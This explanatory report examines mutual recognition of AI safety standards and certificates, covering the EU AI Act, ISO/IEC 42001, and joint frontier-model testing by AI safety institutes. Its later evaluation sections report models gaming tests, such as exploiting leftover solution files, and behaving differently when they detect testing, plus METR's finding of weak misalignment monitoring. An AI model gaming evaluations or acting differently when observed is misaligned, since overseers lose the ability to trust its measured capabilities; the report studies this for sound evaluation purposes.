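# Mutual recognition of AI safety standards between countries, and whether it prevents a race to the bottom or blocks regulation

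## What does it mean to recognise another country's AI safety standards?

Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's safety rules, tests or certificates in place of their own. Governments have used it for decades to let medicines, radios and electrical goods cross borders without a second round of checks. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem, because developers often offer the same model in many countries at once. If each country requires its own test before release, the developer has to repeat much the same work.

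Supporters of recognition for AI hope it would avoid this duplicated testing and stop governments from weakening their rules one after another to attract firms, a pattern known as a race to the bottom. Critics fear that a country that has promised to accept its partners' standards can no longer demand more than they do. The outcome depends largely on what the country has agreed to accept.

### Standards, rules, assessments and accreditation

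People use "AI safety standard" loosely to mean a document, a law, a test or a certificate. A country can accept one of these from abroad and refuse the others.

A technical standard is a published specification of how to make, test or manage something. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which governs members' product rules, defines a standard as a document with which compliance "is not mandatory". It calls a similar document that firms must obey a "technical regulation". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023) notes that a voluntary standard becomes mandatory when a law enforces it. Some laws instead set a goal and leave the standard voluntary, but presume that a firm following a named standard has met the goal. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk systems.

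Conformity assessment means showing that a product or organisation meets a requirement, through testing, inspection, audit or certification. In accreditation, an official body confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do this work, without examining the products it will later judge.

An example from the AI industry has most of these pieces. In January 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It got the certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certification firm accredited by the American accreditor ANAB (the ANSI National Accreditation Board). Accreditors also recognise one another across borders, a principle that UKAS, the British accreditor, describes as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". ANAB's *Global Accreditation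 Cooperation* states that a body of the same name has managed these arrangements since 1 January 2026, replacing the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC).

Mutual recognition arrangements among accreditors are private and voluntary, and they place no obligation on governments. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) point this out in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, their survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A certificate for a company's management also doesn't show that a particular model is safe. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which describes a trial assessment of software that reads emotions from faces, treats the difference between a management standard and a product assessment as critical. It acknowledges that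 its trial, which used a German assessment catalogue, would not satisfy European law.

Even specialists can confuse mutual recognition with other forms of cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, has a category whose title begins with "mutual recognition of certification". Its criteria include membership of the accreditors' network, a memorandum on AI with another country and joint investigations. A country could meet all three without accepting any foreign test of an AI model.

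### Forms of acceptance, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the forms by how much the importing country gives up, meaning the country where the foreign product goes on sale.

| Form | Who tests | Whose rule applies | What the importing country gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Its own bodies | Its own | Nothing |
| Recognition of foreign test results | A foreign laboratory | Its own | The repeat test |
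| Recognition of foreign certificates | A foreign certifier that it trusts | Its own | Its own verdict before the product goes on sale |
| Equivalence | Bodies in the exporting country | The exporting country's, once the importing country finds it as protective as its own | The details of its rule, but not its level of protection |
| Recognition of the foreign rule | Bodies in the exporting country | The exporting country's | The power to hold imports to its own rule |
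| Full harmonisation | Any body that qualifies under the common rule | The common rule | The power to set a different rule |

With a common vocabulary, governments agree on terms, methods and ways of reporting, but each still does its own testing. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership of roughly this kind in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists shared information on the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), shared good practice in evaluation, joint work on technical standards and a plan to explore coordinated evaluations. A month later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They promised common technical standards and evaluation results in a standardised format. They also committed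 to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", but none agreed to accept another's rules or certificates.

Policy papers often call such efforts "interoperability", a broad term. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, which could describe almost any row of the table. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi) more usefully separates the alignment of rules from the alignment of institutions, and it is institutional alignment that can let one country's body rely on the work of another's.

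An importing country that recognises foreign test results accepts the measurement, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused, but still decides for itself whether the figure is good enough. Under the World Trade Organization agreement, members must accept foreign results "whenever possible", even where the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. Accreditation counts as evidence of the laboratory's competence.

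A country can accept a foreign certifier's verdict that a product meets the country's own rules. Classic mutual recognition agreements work this way, and Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 of them. A certifier in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules and issues a certificate, and the product then goes on sale with no further test. The importing country keeps its safety goals and technical requirements but loses some control, and some regulators have found even that too much. After the United States and the European Union signed such an agreement in 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration was unwilling to change its own checks on low-risk medical devices.

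Under equivalence, the importing country accepts a foreign rule in place of its own if it decides that the two protect people equally well by different means. One country might require outside experts to attack a model before release, while another has a government laboratory do it. The World Trade Organization agreement obliges members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign rule adequately fulfils the objectives of their own. The importing country makes the decision and can do so product by product.

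Whereas equivalence keeps out a product made to the foreign rule until the importing country lets it in, *mutual recognition of rules* lets it in unless the importing country can claim an exception, and the procedures for doing so are usually difficult. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples of this among OECD countries, the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, a good that can lawfully be sold in either country can lawfully be sold in the other. In most cases the two governments assume that their safety objectives are equivalent.

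Neither example would be easy to copy. Australia and New Zealand have similar legal systems and a long history of economic integration, and they write common rules for some of the riskier products, including food. The EU has a court and a permanent executive to enforce mutual recognition. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* also treats the two as exceptions and says most regulatory cooperation has "followed a path of least resistance".

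Under *full harmonisation*, every country adopts the same rule, so there is no different foreign rule to recognise. Much then depends on whether a country may set stricter requirements than the common rule.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor is a shared minimum that each country may exceed, while a ceiling is a shared level that no country may exceed for the products covered. EU law has both. *European Union directives*, a summary on the EU's official legal website, EUR-Lex, explains that minimum harmonisation lets a member state set higher standards than the directive does. Under maximum harmonisation, the directive sets both the lower and the upper limit.

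Suppose a single number from 0 to 10 could measure safety. For an AI model, it might represent how thoroughly the developer must look for dangerous abilities before release. Country A wants level 8, country B wants level 4, and they agree on a shared standard of 5. Suppose also that safety costs money, so firms supply only the level the law requires.

If 5 is a minimum, country A keeps its rule of 8 and applies it to everyone, including exporters from country B. Shoppers in A notice no change. B has to raise its own rule from 4 to 5.

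If 5 is a ceiling, A has to cut its rule from 8 to 5 and admit any product that reaches 5. A cautious firm may still sell at 8, since the ceiling limits only what the law can require, but by assumption none does. B may keep its domestic rule at 4, and would have to raise it to 5 only if the agreement also set a floor.

If A simply accepts B's rule, the shared 5 no longer applies. Products from B can be sold in A at level 4, while A's own products must meet level 8. A's law stays in force but now binds only its own firms. Those firms pay for level 8 while their competitors pay for level 4, which gives them a reason to lobby for a weaker rule or move to B. Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, a good need only meet the rules of the place where it was produced or the place through which it was imported. On those terms, a firm from a third country could also sell in A at level 4 by importing its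 products through B.

The next table gives the lowest level on sale in each case, together with two arrangements that people easily overlook.

| Arrangement | B's products in A | A's own products in A | Products in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| A accepts certificates from B that a product meets A's rule | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 is a floor | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 is a ceiling | 5 | 5 | 4 |
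| 5 is both floor and ceiling | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A accepts B's rule | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 is a floor, and A accepts B's rule | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Countries accept each other's certificates far more often than each other's rules, and accepting certificates leaves A's standard at 8. The weakness is that certifiers in B may pass products that reach only 6, in which case A gets 6 even though its law still requires 8.

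In the last row, both governments can truthfully describe the 5 as a minimum, but A must admit whatever B allows, so the 5 is also the most that A can require of imports. The EU has a similar combination in sectors such as machinery and toys, where it fixes common safety objectives and leaves most of the rest to mutual recognition, as Correia de Brito and colleagues describe. Whether A can keep its 8 therefore depends on whether it may turn away a product that meets the minimum.

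Even when countries agree only on minimum standards, a separate legal text can limit how far each country may exceed them. *Room to move?*, a study of minimum harmonisation in the EU, explains that member states may go beyond the common minimum, but only as far as the EU's founding treaty allows. Similarly, a country could agree to minimum AI safety standards in one document and find that a trade agreement limits how much stricter its own rules can be.

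The dispute over recognition is largely about these rows. The hope that recognition will prevent a race to the bottom fits the floor, where B rises from 4 to 5 and A loses nothing. The fear that it will block regulation fits the ceiling, where A falls from 8 to 5, and fits accepting B's rule even better. All of these can be called recognition, or alignment on shared standards. Howell and Ifayemi want governments to align their requirements for documenting AI models, but they also warn against agreement on "a lowest common denominator".

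Real rules don't have numerical levels of protection, so the argument is harder to settle than the example suggests. Correia de Brito and colleagues, writing mainly about industrial goods, observe that it is often difficult to determine whether two countries' objectives are equivalent. For AI, Howell and Ifayemi report that there is no consensus even on the best ways to manage the risks. A's level 8 may be mostly paperwork that protects nobody better than B's level 4 does, in which case a ceiling would do A very little harm. Or B's rule may in fact give half the protection. Under equivalence, A makes that judgement for itself, while under a ceiling or mutual recognition of rules it has largely given up the judgement in advance.

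## Can an AI system certified in one country be accepted in another today?

Private customers may accept a foreign AI certificate if they wish, but as of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to oblige one government to accept another country's certificate that an AI system is safe. The European Union's AI Act would let assessors in another country do the work of European ones, but only once the EU has signed an agreement with that country.

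Suppose a developer in Singapore has two products, one that ranks job applicants and one that examines hospital scans for signs of disease. A Singaporean assessor has tested and certified both, and the developer wants to sell them in the EU.

### The route into the EU market

The developer first has to find out whether the AI Act treats each product as high-risk, the category that carries most of the Act's duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes two routes into that category. The product safety route covers AI that is a regulated product or part of one. It applies to the scan reader because medical software of this kind already needs outside approval. The other route is Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, including employment. The Act exempts some listed tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never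 those that profile people, so a program that scores applicants on their personal records remains high-risk.

| | Hiring system | Scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Annex III lists employment | It is a medical device that needs outside approval |
| Who assesses it | The developer | A notified body |
| Certificate from an outside assessor | Not needed | Needed |
| High-risk duties start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

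Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Act states these mostly as goals. It sets no limit, for instance, on how often a hiring system may rank a well-qualified applicant too low. The developer can work out its own way of showing it has met the goals, or follow a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request to support a particular law.

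Under Article 40, a system is presumed to meet the matching requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This gives the developer a reason to choose the standard. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*.

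According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption leaves it to public authorities to disprove conformity. An authority could still do so, for example with evidence that the hiring system scores women lower than equally qualified men. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without a cited standard, every provider would have to devise its own proof of conformity, and assessors would have little basis for comparing cases.

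The presumption of conformity does not depend on the developer's nationality. A Singaporean firm that follows the European standard gets the same presumption as a German firm. If it follows a Singaporean standard instead, it gets no presumption, even if that standard is stricter.

The hiring system's developer checks its own work under a procedure called internal control. For the scan reader, a *notified body*, which is an assessor designated by an EU member state, must examine the product under medical device law and, once the AI Act's duties apply, against the AI requirements as well.

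The EU accepts a foreign developer's own declaration that its hiring system complies, but it won't accept an independent foreign assessor's certificate for a system that reads medical scans. Governments are more careful about who can act as a notified body because it decides whether other companies' products may go on sale. A developer answers for its own product, and authorities can act against it later.

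For either product, the developer then compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and appoints a representative in the EU. It must also enter the hiring system in an EU database. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, describes this duty. The developer can include the Singaporean test report in the technical file as evidence, but whoever reads the file decides how much weight to give it. Some duties fall on the customer, and the seller's certificates cannot fulfil them. For example, a public authority that uses the hiring system must first assess its effect on fundamental rights.

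### Foreign assessors under Article 39

The AI Act allows an assessor outside the EU to do a notified body's job under two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 39* page. The EU must have concluded an agreement with the assessor's country, and the assessor must either meet the requirements that Article 31 places on notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Those requirements cover matters such as independence, competence and confidentiality.

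Here, "equivalent" describes the assessor, not the foreign country's AI rules. An authorised Singaporean assessor would still test the scan reader against EU law. Like country A in the earlier example, the EU would keep its own level of protection but risk relying on a lenient assessor.

The European Commission's *Recital 127* page, which explains the clause, links mutual recognition to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization and says that the Commission should "in particular pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't itself create a duty, so the Commission isn't breaking any rule by not having concluded an agreement yet.

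The EU would not need new legislation to begin. The part of the Act that contains Article 39 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The EU still needs an agreement that covers AI. It has recognition agreements with several countries for goods such as radio equipment, but each one names the product laws it covers, and negotiators would have to add the AI Act. The European Commission also acknowledged in 2025 that member states were late in designating assessors at home.

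In the meantime, a Singaporean laboratory can take part without a treaty. A notified body may subcontract specific tasks to it if the developer agrees and the laboratory meets the same requirements. The notified body keeps full responsibility. A foreign certification firm can also set up a subsidiary in a member state and apply for designation there. Both options make use of foreign expertise, but a body that European authorities supervise makes the final decision.

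### European standards and dates in late 2026

For now, the presumption of conformity is of little use to either product, because the EU has only one harmonised standard for the AI Act. That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, calls it the first standard to support the Act and says that it applies to all sectors.

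CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Firms could buy and follow it that month, but it gave them no presumption of conformity until 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the legal effect comes from the citation, not from the standard itself.

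A country can adopt a standard without adopting the law it supports. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announces the same document as a British standard, BS EN 18286, although Britain has left the EU and the AI Act isn't British law. British exporters can use the standard to prepare for the EU market, but its adoption doesn't mean that Britain has accepted any EU rule or that the EU has accepted British certificates.

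Besides quality management, the Commission asked for standards in nine other areas. These include risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, which relate much more closely to how a system behaves. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the remaining standards were still in development in October 2026. The cybersecurity draft is fairly well advanced. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* entry, it went out for formal comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The Commission would then have to review the final text before citing it.

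For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission hasn't yet requested any standards. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. *Article 41* of the Act also allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" itself in certain circumstances.

On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations writing the EU's AI standards are more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters even more to firms and governments outside Europe, because experts join the committee by applying through their national standards bodies. A Singaporean developer therefore has no direct way to join, but will have to meet whatever standards the committee sets.

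The EU postponed its rules partly because the standards were missing. The amending law, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

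In December 2026, the Singaporean developer can sell its hiring system in the EU without taking any of the steps the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, though data protection and discrimination laws still apply. The scan reader needs its ordinary medical device certificate but no assessment under the AI Act. Neither product yet faces a legal requirement that a foreign AI certificate could satisfy.

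### Rules outside the EU

Elsewhere, the question of recognition often doesn't arise, because few countries require a certificate for AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a comparison of 24 countries by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026). Under the Act as the legislature passed it, developers of high-impact systems should try to obtain certification, though it isn't a condition of sale, and public bodies should prefer certified products when they buy such systems.

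The Korean Act has no counterpart to Article 39. It does treat a firm that has taken equivalent measures under other laws as having met the duties for high-impact AI, but that clause seems to deal with overlap between Korean statutes, such as the AI Basic Act and the law on digital medical products. A European or Singaporean certificate might help persuade a Korean buyer or official, but the Act gives it no fixed weight.

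Japan's AI law promotes the technology and sets no certification requirement, so there is no domestic certificate for a foreign one to replace. China, by contrast, requires providers of many generative AI services for the public to complete a security assessment and file with regulators. Its 2023 measures on these services do not provide for accepting a foreign assessment instead.

Cities can add requirements too. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year, as Faveri and colleagues describe. The developer's self-assessment for the EU would not meet this requirement. However, the rule does not restrict the auditor's nationality, so a competent Singaporean auditor could probably do the work without an agreement between governments. Recognition agreements matter mainly where the law requires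 a government-approved assessor.

There are so many AI standards and laws that firms often don't know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Faveri and colleagues point to one dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and another of over 200 American state and federal laws and regulations.

Governments have tried to reduce the confusion with *crosswalks*, tables that match the items in one framework to those in another. In October 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A Singaporean developer can use it to see which of its existing records it can use to answer an American customer's questions.

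A crosswalk saves reading and paperwork, but it shows only that two documents cover the same subjects. For example, both may address robustness, but one may call for a test and the other for a written policy. This crosswalk also doesn't lead to any approval in the United States, because the NIST framework is voluntary.

Harmonised standards in the EU contain a similar table, matching each of their clauses to a provision of the law. Bisconti and Galisai explain that independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the table, and that a vague mapping weakens the presumption of conformity. A mapping between two countries' frameworks could in principle gain similar force if a government gave it a role in law and paid someone to check it.

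### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

The AI certificate most readily accepted across borders today is the one for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Anthropic uses. Accreditors examine one another before they join the international arrangement, each accreditor checks certifiers, and each certifier audits companies. A customer in Tokyo who doesn't know Schellman, Anthropic's certifier, can therefore confirm that it was accredited by a body that Japan's own accreditor recognises.

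ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets additional requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including knowledge of AI. All of this gives the customer some assurance that a competent outsider did the audit.

The audit examines how the organisation runs its AI work. Auditors read policies, interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation has assigned responsibility, assessed risks and effects on people, and corrected faults. They return every year for a lighter check and carry out a full audit every three years. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It also chooses controls from a list in the standard and must justify any it leaves out.

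Suppose the Singaporean developer has a rule against releasing its hiring system if the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women differ by more than 20%. Tests find a gap of 15%, a manager signs the release and the developer files the results. An auditor can confirm that the developer set a limit, ran the test and followed its own procedure. The certificate doesn't show that 15% is acceptable or that the test was good. Another certified company could set its limit at 5%.

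This information has some value, because a developer with records and someone in charge is less risky than one with neither, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

However, the certificate doesn't satisfy the AI Act. The European Commission says that European standards should preferably build on international ones, and European bodies can adopt an ISO standard in full. But the Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 didn't match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested EN 18286. Much of a company's work to get certified under the international standard may carry over, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

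A certificate for the product would give more evidence of safety, but it is harder to write and to recognise abroad. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so two honest laboratories may disagree. Developers update models often, so a certificate issued in March may not describe the model on sale in June. A general AI standard also can't set one error limit for every use, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

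The proposed remedy is to treat a test as reproducible when the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, even if individual outputs differ. Laboratories would report how much results vary between runs and types of hardware, and developers would supply a test environment in which others could repeat the work. Sector-specific standards would then set the limits, and major changes to a model would trigger a new assessment. These measures would give an importing country some way to check a foreign result before relying on it. Until standards include such measures, a government that accepts a foreign certificate for an AI product is relying more on its trust in the assessor than on the measurement.

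### Recognition in the 2026 country comparison

Qiao and colleagues compared 24 countries on 22 indicators, including mutual recognition of certification. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had "relatively stable arrangements" for mutual recognition by the end of August 2026. This seems at first to contradict the claim that no government recognises foreign AI certificates. About two-thirds of the countries had such arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than 40% had them for independent verification.

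Even the figure of seven is weak evidence of recognition, because only one of the indicator's six yes-or-no criteria, membership of the accreditors' network, concerns recognition of certificates. That network covers laboratories and certifiers of every kind, including those that test drinking water. The other criteria cover memoranda on AI, joint investigations, channels for cross-border complaints about AI, rulings on foreign AI providers, and checks on foreign AI services or their access to the market.

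The scoring weakens the link further. The top two of the five tiers count as stable. The first requires all six criteria. The second requires a joint investigation or similar cooperation, a ruling on a foreign provider, and either a complaints channel or a review of foreign services, but it doesn't require any recognition. A country could reach it by jointly investigating foreign AI companies, penalising one of them and checking the rest before they enter its market, which is nearly the opposite of accepting another country's approval.

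The comparison also doesn't prove that no recognition exists. It draws on public documents, and Qiao and colleagues caution that a failure to find evidence doesn't show that an arrangement is absent. Their criteria don't cover whether a country accepts foreign AI safety certificates, so they could have missed a case. Their recommendations are better evidence that countries don't yet recognize each other's model safety evaluation results. They advise countries to begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and then to "gradually explore mutual recognition of results".

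## Can one government rely on another's tests of a frontier model?

One government can use another's test of a frontier model as evidence, but it can't safely rely on the verdict alone. The result depends on how the tester ran the test, and much of the information an outsider would need to judge that result is confidential. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, don't yet accept one another's results, but they have compared methods since 2024 and agreed on some good practices.

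### What a frontier evaluation measures

When a laboratory in Singapore measures the voltage of a phone charger, a laboratory in Germany can expect to get nearly the same number. Both use the same unit and calibrate their instruments against shared references, and the charger stays the same between the two tests.

In a frontier evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and record how many it completes. The tasks might include answering questions about viruses or breaking into a simulated company network. The testers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model could help a criminal attack a real company. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers call bringing out a model's abilities *capability elicitation*.

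A badly chosen prompt shows little about what a model could do with a better one, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Tools also affect results, since a model that can run code and read the error messages can solve problems that it would fail if it could only write text. The company that hosts the model can make a difference too, because hosts sometimes compress a model or limit how much text it can take in.

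The computing budget can change the result even more. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows ten attempts will see at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for a tester who allows only one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the usual computing limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to improve.

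The version of the model matters too. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Some of that gap may be luck. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes in twenty attempts would still be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. A foreign government that received only the two percentages, without the number of attempts, couldn't do this calculation.

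Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. Testing with them off shows what the model can do if someone gets around them or steals the model, while testing with them on shows what an ordinary user can get from it, but only where the safeguards are running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, which a test of the public product would have missed.

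Models can also cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and their written output doesn't always show that they detected them.

Two competent testers can give very different impressions of the same model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run it finished. The security firm Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the "Elite" class. Both results can be right, because the targets were different. A government that saw only one might badly misjudge the model.

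A government can generally rely more easily on a foreign finding that a model can do something dangerous than on a finding that it can't. One genuine success proves the ability, whereas a failure may only show that the tester ran out of money or ideas. This makes mutual recognition of approvals harder, because approval to sell a model usually rests on a finding that it can't do something dangerous.

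### Joint tests by the institutes

The institutes have tested the same models together to find out how much these differences matter. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain has become its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

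In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had made available for download. They examined its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text it had been given. They used two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and wrote down their methods so that the other members could compare them. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the testers also debugged code together before the members discussed the results. The main lesson was that small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model to run, could noticeably change a score.

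The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its second testing exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The group tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards.

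The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. Human reviewers and the AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed, so part of the difference between two scores could come from the grader. The participants concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers. For Kenya, this means a refusal rate measured in English is weak evidence of how the model will respond in Kiswahili.

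The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The same nine members took part. According to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the tasks concerned leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The testers ran both open and closed models on public benchmarks, mainly to find problems of method. Testers have more to keep the same with an agent, including the software that connects the model to its tools, the isolated computer it works on and the number of steps it may take.

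The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises don't include the United States, although it belongs to the network and most of the leading developers are based there. The first two exercises also used models that anyone could download. That suits research on methods, but it avoids the hardest problem for recognition, which is how a foreign institute gets access to a company's unreleased model.

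In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. Under the guide, testers should always score answers in the same way, but they may need different prompts for different models to see each model's best performance. They should record the model version, host, reasoning effort, safeguards and full logs. They should also tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, since tuning on the final questions can inflate the score.

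An importing government could use that list to check a foreign report. However, the guide covers only automated tests of models, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out the parts that matter most for a decision about a frontier model: tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) states that the network will next focus particularly on agents.

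The guide recommends that testers compare their early results with the developer's scores or other published ones to find out whether a host is running a degraded copy of a model. This can catch faults, but it makes the outside test less independent if the developer's score is the only one available.

### The setup error in AISI's cyber range

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

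AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. But AISI also disclosed that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than it intended. The network had no active defenders, and the models' cyber safeguards were off.

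The result still has some value despite these facts, because AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. But "12 out of 12" on its own would mislead another government. To judge how much the extra access helped, that government would have to know what the access was and whether the models used it, and ideally it would rerun the test with the error fixed. An error in the other direction would be more dangerous, because if a fault had blocked the model, the testers might have mistaken its failure for a lack of ability.

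The budget mattered here too. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester who stopped every run after 15 hours would have recorded about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs as failures, and more than half of GPT-6 Astra's.

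AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Once the best models all pass a test, it no longer shows which is most capable. An agreement that named a particular test would therefore need frequent revision.

### What METR learned from confidential evidence

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic gave a fuller, internal version of the report to METR, an independent evaluation group.

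In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

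A foreign government that accepted the public verdict would have reached the same answer as METR, but it could easily have misunderstood why it was true. Some of the protection may carry over to the next model if good monitoring keeps the risk low, but if the risk is low because the current model has limited ability, the verdict may stop being true as soon as a more capable one arrives.

METR's review also had limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

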